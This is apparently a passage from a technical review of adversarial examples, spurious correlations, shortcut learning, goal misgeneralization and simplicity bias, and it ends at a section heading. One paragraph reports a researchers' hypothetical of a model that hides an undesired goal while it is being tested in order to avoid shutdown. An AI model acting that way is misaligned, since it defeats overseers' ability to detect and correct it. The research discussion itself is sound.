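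On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues had found the two kinds almost equally useful under supervised training alone. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks of different designs, but poorly between a supervised and a contrastive network of the same design.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one method of training and not real features. Their results show that these patterns differ from features such as ears or a tail, which every method picks up. But the results don't refute Ilyas and colleagues, who call a feature useful if it predicts the label. Training without labels does little to make a network pick out a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting the label. Much of this disagreement is about what "real" means. The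 division between training methods is also not absolute. An attack built for contrastive learning reduced accuracy on the classification task only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but a simplified version reduced it to 33.2%.

### Other copies of the same model

Nakkiran showed that bugs exist, but not how often ordinary attacks exploit them. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues measured this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. For each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random seed, and averaged the four networks' outputs. They then compared the average output for the original image with the average output for the adversarial one. A large difference means the attack probably altered a pattern that all the networks use, while almost no difference means it probably exploited a quirk of the attacked network.

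The score for an image is

JS(average output for the original, average output for the altered image) ÷ ρ.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The divisor ρ is the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes. If an attack changes a network's label for an image from dog to frog, a score of 1 means that other networks' outputs for the original and altered images differ as much as their outputs for a real dog and a real frog typically do. A score near 0 indicates an adversarial bug.

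The table gives the results for a standard ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 under a 100-step PGD attack. The scores cover only successful attacks. The last column is a rough estimate, found by multiplying the share of bugs by how far the network's accuracy fell from 94.1%, its accuracy on unaltered images.

| Limit per pixel | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.05 | Approximate bugs per 100 test images |
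|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% | 14 |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% | 29 |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% | 10 |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% | fewer than 1 |

Whether adversarial examples are mostly bugs therefore depends on the size of the change. Crawford and colleagues also measured how large a change had to be to alter the patterns that the networks share. The average was 0.013 of the brightness range, or a little over 3/255. An attack limited to 1/255 usually can't alter these patterns, but it may find a blind spot close to the image. An attack limited to 8/255 can alter them in nearly every image, and the gradient tends to lead to such changes because the shared patterns had the most influence on the network during training. When the limit rises from 1/255 to 3/255, the estimated number of bugs doubles, but their share of adversarial examples falls because the stronger attack succeeds on many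 more images.

The results depend on the chosen cut-off of 0.05. At 1/255, 23.1% of successful attacks scored below 0.01 and 64.3% below 0.10, and Crawford and colleagues think that bugs and feature-based examples probably lie on a continuum. The table also covers only the examples that an ordinary gradient attack finds. Bugs almost disappear from it at 8/255, but Nakkiran produced bugs with that same limit, so an attack that avoids shared patterns can still find them.

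Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when they shift slightly, provides better evidence for two separate weaknesses because it affected only one of them. It reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 51.4% to 9.2%, but the change needed to alter shared patterns stayed at 0.013. Adversarial training helped with both weaknesses. It raised the change needed to 0.051, about 13/255, and bugs made up 26.1% of the successful attacks at 8/255 and 2.3% at 32/255. The shift from bugs to features therefore occurred in this network too, but at larger attack sizes.

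The same score helps explain why networks trained on the "robust" images of Ilyas and colleagues, which keep mostly the features of an adversarially trained network, can still be vulnerable. Li and colleagues found that ordinary training on these images gave little robustness against stronger attacks, and inferred that the data could not be the only source of vulnerability. Crawford and colleagues also found that, under an attack of 8/255, their network trained on such images was 2.0% accurate, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. If bugs were responsible, most of the successful attacks should have had low scores, but only 6.4% were below 0.05. The network had apparently learned to use fragile patterns, which the "robust" images still contained.

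### Whether different seeds share features

This assumes that networks trained from different seeds learn the same patterns from the data. Crawford and colleagues rely on earlier findings that such networks, especially convolutional ones like ResNet50, have similar decision boundaries. They expect the assumption to fail where performance varies a lot between training runs.

They tested the measure in two ways. First, they trained new networks on relabelled adversarial images. With random target labels, networks trained on ordinary adversarial images reached 62.0% accuracy on real photographs, while those trained on images built by Nakkiran's method not to transfer reached 11.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. When a fixed rule set the target labels, the figures were 33.4% and 7.8%. Adversarial images that fool only one network thus contain little that a new network can learn. Second,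 they applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes that the original network had seen in training. The network still gave the target label to 95.1% of the ordinary adversarial images, but to only 3.9% of the non-transferring ones, 85.7% of which it now classified correctly.

It is less safe to infer the opposite, that an error shared between networks reflects a real pattern in the data. In the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, attacks worked through interference. Few of them transferred between seeds when the networks arranged their features differently, but nearly all did when the arrangements matched. By the seed test, most of these attacks would count as bugs in the first case and features in the second, although the mechanism was the same. The same problem probably affects classifiers of photographs, because when Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on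 CIFAR-10 from several seeds, the overlaps between classes followed much the same pattern each time, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99.

A high score therefore rules out an accident of one training run, but it doesn't distinguish a fragile pattern in the data from a shared way of packing features. Many of the 99.9% of attacks at 8/255 that count as feature-based could work through superposition.

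### Changing the amount of superposition

Gorton and Lewis used toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then rebuild them. A network packs its features more tightly, increasing superposition, when each one is seldom active, so they varied how often the features were active across 30 networks, from always to 10% of the time. Vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from a dip where the features settled into opposite pairs. This method changes the data as well as the packing, although Gorton and Lewis argue that rarer features should, if anything, have made the networks look more robust. They then tested the reverse effect by adversarially training the networks, which reduced superposition for the same data. Average interference in the ordinary networks was about twice that in the robust ones.

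In ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training changes superposition, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a real network. They couldn't measure it directly either, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. A sparse autoencoder should make larger errors when the original network has packed more features together. The errors were smaller for networks with stronger adversarial training, and Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition. Even if they are right, the result doesn't show that superposition made the ordinary network vulnerable, because adversarial training also changes which patterns a network uses.

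Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training first discards non-robust features, and that the network then needs less superposition because it has fewer features to store. He used the same kind of toy network and designated 30 of the 100 features as robust and 70 as non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at every level of sparsity he tried. But he had made the robust features 30 times as strong as the others, and had set the size of the attack at a tenth of the average input's size. The attack was therefore at least about five times as large as the signal from a non-robust feature, so the network gained almost nothing by keeping one. The experiment shows that the two explanations can fit together, but not that they do in a real network.

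Stevinson and colleagues varied the packing more directly, by changing the number of classes a small network had to represent and the number of dimensions it had to represent them in. Accuracy under attack was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions, even though there were more classes to tell apart. When they forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not affect that class's inputs.

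In these small networks, the attacks PGD found closely matched those the theory predicted. To see whether the same held for photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the output. They used the overlaps between classes to predict how an attack that made the network mistake a truck for a car would affect the evidence for horses, ships and other uninvolved classes. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when CIFAR-10's ten classes were squeezed into two dimensions, but 0.16 with ten dimensions. In networks without a narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

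### Evidence against superposition as the main cause

These results show that attacks exploit interference when there is a lot of it, but not that removing the interference would make an image classifier robust. Another measurement by Stevinson and colleagues suggests that it might not. When they widened the last layer from two dimensions to ten, the average overlap between classes fell from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under an attack of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. The wider network was also far more accurate on unaltered photographs, so the attack spoiled a larger share of its correct answers. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that vulnerability doesn't come from a general lack of capacity. The figures are also evidence that interference in the last layer isn't the main source of vulnerability in an ordinary classifier, although superposition in earlier layers could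 still be.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found a more direct conflict in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many separate features a layer carries, giving more weight to features with a larger share of the total activation, and divided the result by the number of neurons. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should always lower this figure. Training lowered it when the task was hard or the network was small, but for simple tasks and networks with plenty of capacity, the number of features increased while robustness improved.

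Bereska and colleagues take this to contradict the superposition explanation. It does contradict the simple version, in which more features per neuron always means less robustness. But a network could hold more features and still arrange them so that their overlaps do less harm. Gorton and Lewis saw a hint of this in their toy networks, some of which were more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest. Both studies also relied on sparse autoencoders, which are an indirect measure, and neither established how the autoencoder results relate to the true number of features in an image network.

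Another objection is that researchers have reported that deep, narrow networks are harder to fool than shallow, wide ones with the same number of parameters. The opposite should be true if narrow layers pack features more tightly. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also found that making a network narrower or shallower can improve its robustness, with a slightly larger benefit from reducing width. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports designs that are more compact and more robust than the standard wide networks.

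This evidence is weaker than it looks. Both studies used adversarially trained networks, and adversarial training may itself change how a network packs its features. A narrow layer might also store fewer features instead of packing the same number more tightly, so width is a poor substitute for measuring superposition directly. The findings do count against the prediction that a wider network should regain robustness simply because it has more room for features.

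### Errors on unaltered photographs

If networks rely on fragile patterns, those patterns should sometimes mislead them without any attack. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for such cases among the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet. They picked out the photographs that an adversarially trained network labelled correctly and a standard network did not, which made up 3% to 5% of the total. For ResNet50 there were 2,140, compared with 5,002 that only the standard network labelled correctly.

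Removing fine detail from the 2,140 photographs corrected the standard network's answer on 31.8% of them, which suggests that the detail had misled it. But the detail was not misleading in itself, since the original wrong label appeared only 0.17% of the time when Zhang and colleagues transferred the detail to other photographs. Cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 photographs from the set and added 873 new ones.

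The explanation of Ilyas and colleagues allows for such errors, because a useful feature only has to agree with the label on average and can suggest the wrong label for a particular photograph. The transfer result fits their explanation less easily, since a pattern that is evidence for "frog" in one picture should be at least weak evidence in another. That evidence might still have been present in the second photograph but too weak to outweigh everything else.

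The 31.8% also needs a comparison. Zhang and colleagues chose photographs that the standard network always got wrong, so any alteration that changed some of its answers could only raise its score. Two standard networks with different seeds would also disagree about some photographs, and unless we know how many, we can't tell how much of the 3% to 5% is due to fragile patterns. Comparing two such networks would also help to check Crawford and colleagues' assumption about seeds. *Natural Jammers* does show that the affected photographs vary with the network's design. The sets for two designs usually had less than 15% of their combined photographs in common.

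### Compatible explanations and the missing experiment

Bugs and non-robust features are compatible explanations, and Nakkiran accepts that both exist, as do Ilyas and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, ordinary attacks find many bugs when the permitted change is very small and almost none at 8/255. Superposition is compatible with either explanation, since it could give a faint but real pattern a strong influence on the output or create a weakness that appears in only one training run. The evidence rules out both the claim that all adversarial examples are bugs and the claim that all of them exploit useful patterns. It is still unclear whether superposition is the main cause in real image classifiers, and the small effect of widening the last layer is a reason to doubt that it is.

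To test whether interference is a major cause of adversarial examples, researchers would have to change the superposition in a real classifier while keeping its training data and the patterns it uses the same. If robustness then improved substantially, interference would be a major cause. If it hardly changed, the fragility would probably lie in the patterns themselves. No method for this exists yet. Adversarial training can't isolate the effect of superposition because it may also discard fragile patterns, and widening the last layer doesn't stop the rest of the network from packing its features as before.

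## What makes a feature spurious

Adversarial examples mostly depend on changes that people can't see, but a classifier can also fail because it relies on a visible feature, such as the grass behind a cow, that no longer appears with the label in new pictures. Researchers call such a feature spurious but disagree about what makes it so, and several communities have their own name for the problem.

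One medical study has been described using most of these names. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. The AUC is the chance that a random image with pneumonia ranks above a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospital systems, but 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana.

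The preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), describes the problem in statistical terms. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists such pneumonia models as examples of shortcuts, while *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists them as examples of spurious correlations. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes Zech's network as having learned the wrong goal.

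### Six vocabularies

| Vocabulary | Community | Standard example | What counts as the problem | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounding | Statistics | Two quantities that vary together because a third drives both | A correlation without a causal link | Balance the data or adjust for the third quantity |
| Annotation artifacts | NLP | "Not" gives away the label "contradiction" | A word that predicts the label by itself (disputed) | Edit or filter the dataset |
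| Group robustness | Machine learning and vision | Water birds photographed on land | High error on a rare combination of label and attribute | Train for the worst group |
| Shortcut learning | Machine learning and vision | A cow on a beach | A rule that works on standard tests and fails on harder ones | Test on systematically different data |
| Clever Hans behaviour | Explainable AI | A classifier that reads a photographer's tag | A right answer from the wrong cue | Have a person inspect what the model relies on |
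| Goal misgeneralization | AI safety | A game-playing agent that ignores the coin | Competent pursuit of an unintended goal | Vary the training situations |

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it arises by chance or because a third quantity, the confounder, causes both of the others. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) gives the example of tides and bright nights, which both follow the phase of the moon, so lighting up the beach would not change the tide. The usual remedy is to break the link between the confounder and the outcome. Zech and colleagues did this with groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. When 5% of the patients from each system had pneumonia, the network performed consistently on the Indiana images. When the rates were 9% and 1%, it did better on new images from the two systems, but not on the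 Indiana images.

The term "annotation artifacts" comes from work on natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In datasets written by paid crowd workers, negation words are strongly associated with contradiction. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that text produced under more natural conditions doesn't show this correlation.

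Group robustness researchers divide the data into subgroups. In Waterbirds, a dataset from 2019, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. Label and background together define four groups, and a model that relies on the background does badly on the two rare ones. A method called Group DRO therefore trains the model to minimise

max over groups *g* of the average loss in group *g*

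instead of the average loss over all images. It works only if someone has recorded the background of every training image.

In explainable AI, researchers produce heat maps of the pixels that most influenced an answer. Some maps revealed Clever Hans behaviour in classifiers, such as relying on photographers' tags. As a remedy, the researchers sort the heat maps into clusters and have a person judge whether each cue is legitimate.

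The word "confounder" can lead to a jingle error, which is the mistake of treating two different things as the same because they share a name. Many machine-learning papers use the word for the shortcut itself, such as the water behind a water bird. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that the confounder in the causal sense is the bird's own appearance and abilities, which determine both where it lives and what we call it.

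### Whether one word may predict the label

The strictest definition comes from NLP. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, start from the observation that meaning depends on how words combine. "Amazing" appears mostly in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it also occurs in negated and sarcastic ones, and would not judge a review by that word alone. They conclude that in a language-understanding task no single word should carry information about the label. With two labels this means

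*p*(*y* | *x*ᵢ) = 0.5 for every word *x*ᵢ,

and any departure from it is spurious.

In real datasets, a word like "amazing" doesn't appear equally often in positive and negative examples, and collecting more data in the same way doesn't fix the imbalance. Suppose a writer is equally likely to think of a positive or a negative example containing "amazing", but discards each negative one with probability *r* and thinks of another example. The positive share of the examples he keeps is then 1/(2 − *r*). If he discards half of the negative ones, about 67% of the examples he keeps will be positive, however many he writes.

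A larger dataset only makes the bias easier to detect. For a word that occurs *n* times, Gardner and colleagues compare the observed share of a label, *p̂*, with the expected share, *p*₀:

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*).

If a dataset has three equally common labels and a word appears with one of them in 36% of its uses, the word's *z* is 0.6 if it occurs 100 times and 5.7 if it occurs 10,000 times. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI, a standard inference dataset, and used a strict threshold of about 5 because they were running so many tests. They found far more artifacts than earlier searches had suggested, including ordinary words such as "for" and "near", and models gave such words too much weight.

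Someone who only wants to sort film reviews should use the word "amazing" as a feature, because it works. The word is a distraction only for someone who wants to build, or test for, a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this definition treats all predictive words alike. He contrasts it with a causal criterion, which is whether changing one word, and nothing else in the sentence, ever changes the correct label. If it never does, the label is invariant to that word, and any correlation between the two is spurious in the statistician's sense.

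A small invented dataset, built on his model, shows where the criteria give different results. It has 100 reviews, half of them positive, all of the form "The [pizza/sushi] [was/wasn't] [delicious/disappointing]". The reviewers prefer pizza, so 40 of the 50 pizza reviews are positive, compared with 10 of the 50 sushi reviews. They also seldom use negation, so 40 of the positive reviews contain "was delicious" and 10 "wasn't disappointing", while 40 of the negative reviews contain "was disappointing" and 10 "wasn't delicious".

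| Word | Share of its reviews that are positive | Effect of swapping it for the alternative | Gardner and colleagues' criterion | Causal criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pizza | 80% | None | Spurious | Spurious |
| delicious | 80% | Reverses the sentiment | Spurious | Not spurious |
| was | 50% | Reverses the sentiment | Not spurious | Not spurious |

"Pizza" and "delicious" predict the label equally well, so counting how often words occur with each label can't distinguish them. The causal criterion can, because changing "delicious" to "disappointing" changes the label and changing "pizza" to "sushi" doesn't. "Was" doesn't predict the label by itself, but replacing it with "wasn't" reverses the label of every review. How well a word predicts the label by itself therefore doesn't determine whether changing the word changes the label.

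Each criterion guards against a different change in the data. A classifier that relies on "pizza" will fail among reviewers who prefer sushi, and one that relies on "delicious" alone will fail where negation is common. Eisenstein argues that "pizza" is an unsafe cue because frequencies change more readily between settings than word meanings do. But he acknowledges that the frequency of negation can change too, which supports Gardner and colleagues' view.

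His objection is stronger on practical grounds. Every word in the example is uninformative only if praise is equally common for both foods and negation occurs in exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. A larger vocabulary adds more such conditions, so in practice almost every word will be somewhat informative. Someone who understands the task then has to decide which correlations are worth removing. Eisenstein recommends concentrating on features, like "pizza", that count as spurious under both criteria.

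The causal criterion also has a gap, because it doesn't classify negation words as spurious. Those words first drew attention to artifacts, but adding "not" to a sentence really can produce a contradiction. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like these, on which the label partly depends, are more common in NLP than irrelevant ones. A model that ignored them would make new mistakes. *UNMASK* (2026) uses both approaches in sequence, first listing the attributes that change the odds of a label and then testing which of them a classifier relies on.

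### Four reasons for calling a correlation spurious

Few machine-learning papers use the causal definition. Bell and Wang searched an index of research papers for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and retrieved 713 papers with at least one citation and a free PDF. From a random sample of 200, they kept the 49 relevant papers and added 16 from their bibliographies. They both coded these 65 papers and agreed on a set of categories. With an assistant, they then applied the categories to the other 513 papers, 222 of which were relevant, for a total of 287.

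Only 12 of the 287 papers (4%) defined spuriousness causally. The share may be somewhat higher in the field as a whole, because the search terms did not include "confounder", the word most closely tied to causal analysis. Causal definitions also appear in interpretability, where *Probing the Probes* (2025) calls a feature spurious if it predicts a concept without being causally necessary for it. But causal definitions would still be in the minority even if their true share were several times higher.

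Researchers more often judged whether a model should use a correlation by one or more of four criteria, which Bell and Wang call pragmatic frames: the correlation generalizes to new data (126 papers), is relevant to the task (104), does no harm (80), or is one a person would use (53).

Bell and Wang illustrate the choice with the X-ray study. They say the pneumonia network detected a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in a slightly different position at each hospital. However, Zech and colleagues made their heat maps from a separate network, which they trained to identify the hospital and which did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. They also found that most regions of an image revealed the hospital, so the token was one cue among many. The experiment with balanced training sets is good evidence that the pneumonia network used information about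 which hospital an image came from, but its use of the token is an inference.

Suppose the network did use the token. Under the generalizability criterion, whether the token is spurious depends on where people will use the network, because the token fails in Indiana but works on new images from the two original systems. Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely specify which new data a correlation should hold for, and no correlation holds in every possible dataset.

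The token is spurious by the test of relevance if the task is to find signs of disease in the lungs. It is less clearly spurious if the task is to estimate a patient's chance of having pneumonia from all available information, because the token helps separate a group with a rate of 34% from a group with a rate of 1%. The token also fails the test of human-likeness, because a radiologist would not diagnose pneumonia from a piece of metal. But a doctor might reasonably consider which ward a patient came from, and developers who want to outperform doctors will want a network to use some signs that doctors miss. The token is more straightforwardly spurious by the test of harm, because a network that lowers its estimate for every patient at a low-risk hospital may miss the few who are ill, and a good average score can hide those errors.

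These reasons lead to different remedies. Someone concerned about relevance might crop out the token, but this would achieve little while the rest of the image still reveals the hospital. Someone concerned about generalizability would test the network at more hospitals, and someone concerned about harm would count the missed cases at each one. The reasons can also conflict. Online posts that mention minority groups are more often abusive, and this correlation is stable, but a filter that relies on it will remove harmless posts about those groups.

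Bell and Wang conclude that whether a feature is spurious depends on who is judging it. This is true of the choice of standard. But once a hospital has said what the network is for and which patients it will serve, whether the token predicts pneumonia among those patients is a question of fact.

### Can a perfect predictor be spurious?

Two surveys have tried to give the field a single formal definition. Ye and colleagues define a spurious attribute as one that is not truly predictive of the label and that occurs with more than one label. Water backgrounds qualify because some land birds stand in front of water. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* instead defines a correlation as spurious when it is between the label and a feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Such a correlation becomes a shortcut when a model relies on it.

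The definitions differ on whether a perfect correlation can be spurious. Suppose every picture of a water bird carries a photographer's signature and no picture of a land bird does. The signature occurs with only one label, so it is not spurious under Ye and colleagues' definition. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* argues instead that a correlation's strength should not decide whether it is spurious, and that even a correlation of 1 can be.

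The objection is sound, since a model that relies on signatures will fail on unsigned images of water birds. Other formal work avoids the problem by comparing several sets of data. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), a feature is spurious if its distribution within a class differs between training and test data. This can happen no matter how strong the correlation is in training. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compares several environments and looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same in all of them.

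Still, Ye and colleagues' condition limits the remedies. Group DRO can give more weight to unsigned water birds only if the training set contains some. When the correlation is perfect, that group is empty, and the bird and the signature predict the labels equally well. Someone then has to supply more information, for example by adding new pictures or covering the signatures.

The task-based definition has a different weakness because it takes the list of relevant features as given. The survey acknowledges that if the task were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's own features would be spurious. The definition therefore makes the relevance frame precise but doesn't remove the judgement that Bell and Wang describe. The survey is more helpful on where spurious correlations come from. Careless sampling can introduce some, which better sampling would correct.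 But water birds do live near water, so even a perfectly representative sample would contain that correlation.

### The agent that ignored the coin

AI safety researchers encountered the problem in agents, which are programs that choose a series of actions. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward for its actions, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

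Such an agent often picks up the coin by accident, because the coin lies in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and the agent's score hardly changed, which is better evidence that the coin had no influence.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish this behaviour from a failure of capability, in which an agent gets stuck or acts at random. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes. Either the path came from an agent pursuing some reward, or it came from a "device", a fixed rule that pursues nothing. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little of the intended reward and, on average,

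*p*agent(τ) > *p*device(τ).

For a small grid world, they computed the probability that a path came from an agent. It was 0.9999 for a path that led to the goal's old position and 0.07 for a path that showed a failure of capability. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in CoinRun they inferred the goal from behaviour.

To narrow down what that goal was, the researchers built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall, since running right and reaching the wall amount to the same thing in training. The agent kept running right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But its critic, the component that estimates future reward during training, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the component that chooses actions.

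Much of this is shortcut learning under another name. Being at the end of the level predicts reward in training and then stops predicting it, just as grass predicts cows in training images but not in later ones. More varied data helps in both cases. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. Shah and colleagues also apply their term to image classifiers, giving the X-ray network the goal "detect hospital" and the capability "image feature detection". That description adds no predictions to "the network relies on the hospital". Conversely, *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) uses the vocabulary of spurious correlations to describe language-model agents that learned through reinforcement learning to call tools in response to misleading cues. Researchers' choice of name seems to depend partly on which literature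 they know.

The safety term "goal misgeneralization" does add a testable claim about competence. Shah and colleagues apply it to any learning system that could still achieve the intended goal but behaves in a way that fits a different one. They studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which usually does little harm. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed skilfully and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving. Both are failures on unfamiliar inputs, but only in the second did the agent use its skill to produce the wrong result. Goal misgeneralization is therefore a subset of generalization failures, and the distinction is useful when skilful mistakes can do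 more damage than clumsy ones.

The word "goal" fits other cases poorly. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of arithmetic problems with two unknown variables, where the model had to ask for the missing values before answering. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" They describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering. A reader of their companion post, *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, found it awkward to speak of goals and attributed the mistake to faulty pattern-matching. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally, so the two descriptions can both be true.

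Safety researchers also worry about a case that has no counterpart in image classification. Shah and colleagues imagine a model that pursues an undesired goal but knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly. In training it would act exactly like the intended model. Varying the coin's position worked in CoinRun because it exposed the difference between the two goals, which training could then correct. A model that recognised when people were testing it could hide that difference, which a classifier that relies on grass cannot do. This is an extrapolation from much simpler systems, and Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it would arise by itself.

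## Whether networks lack the right feature or fail to use it

A network that labels a duck on a lawn "land bird" is relying on the background, but we can't tell why from the mistake alone. The network may never have learned features that distinguish ducks from land birds, or it may have learned them and still give the background more weight. If it never learned them, the whole network needs retraining, perhaps on different data, but if it did, changing only the last layer may be enough.

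### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made the strongest case that networks can ignore a useful feature. (This is a different Shah from the one who studied goal misgeneralization.) They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. The boundary needs only one piece if every positive example has a value above zero and every negative example has a value below it, but it needs four if positive and negative examples alternate in five bands.

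To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled one feature's values among the test examples so that it no longer predicted the label. The network depended on that feature if accuracy fell to 50% on a two-class task, and did not use it if the outputs stayed the same.

One of their datasets joined two standard image collections. Each picture had a handwritten digit in the top half and a photograph in the bottom half, with 0 always above a car and 1 always above a truck. Either half is enough to solve the task, and a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. But all four network designs they trained on the joined pictures used only the digits. Shuffling the photographs had essentially no effect on the networks' outputs, while shuffling the digits made the networks no better than guessing.

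In an artificial dataset, a simple feature that separated the classes with a single cut could predict 95% of the labels. Several more complex features, which split the data into seven bands, could each predict all of the labels. The networks relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95%, although the same networks reached 100% when the researchers removed it. Neither adversarial training nor combining several networks eliminated the bias toward simple features on such datasets.

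Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. One of the *d* inputs was a one-cut feature, one was a three-band feature and the rest were noise. Training made the weights on the one-cut feature roughly √*d* times as large as those on the three-band feature, or about 100 times as large for 10,000 inputs.

These results explain failures on real photographs only if spurious features are usually the simple ones, and Shah and colleagues offered that as a hypothesis. The features in photographs aren't already identified and ranked by simplicity. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier work therefore used partly artificial data, since nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature.

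### HANS

NLP researchers had reported a similar failure a year earlier. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied natural language inference. They suspected that models were using three shortcuts to decide whether one sentence implies another:

- Lexical overlap: a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This wrongly takes "The doctor was paid by the actor" to imply "The doctor paid the actor".
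- Subsequence: a sentence implies any unbroken run of its words. This wrongly takes "The doctor near the actor danced" to imply "The actor danced".
- Constituent: a sentence implies any complete grammatical unit inside it. This wrongly takes "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to imply "The artist slept".

McCoy and colleagues trained their models on MNLI, a dataset on which the shortcuts work well. For example, 2,158 MNLI examples fit the overlap shortcut and only 261 contradict it. The researchers therefore built HANS, a test set with 10,000 sentence pairs for each shortcut. Each shortcut gives the right answer for only half of its pairs.

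BERT, then one of the best language models, scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS it was nearly always right when the shortcut gave the right answer, but otherwise it averaged about 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents. Guessing would give 50%. It got every pair wrong that only swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Online workers also found the test hard, but they scored 75% when the first sentence implied the second and 77% when it didn't, so they were probably not using the shortcuts.

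BERT scored zero on examples with swapped subjects and objects. McCoy and colleagues argued that this was probably because the examples in MNLI, its training set, had not made clear that the distinction mattered for inference. They doubted that a short period of training on MNLI had erased BERT's ability to tell subjects from objects. Earlier work had found that the same version of BERT was good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires some of that ability.

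To test the effect of the training data, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 examples in the style of HANS to the training set, an increase of about 8%. BERT then did very well on HANS. But when they left some sentence types out of the added examples, the results on those types were mixed. BERT scored 0% on passive sentences that did support the conclusion. It had apparently replaced one shortcut with another, probably because none of the passive sentences in the added examples supported the conclusion.

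HANS and the shuffling test are therefore good evidence that a model relies on a shortcut, but poor evidence that it lacks the information to do better. They examine only a model's outputs, and a network can represent information that doesn't affect its outputs.

### Retraining the last layer

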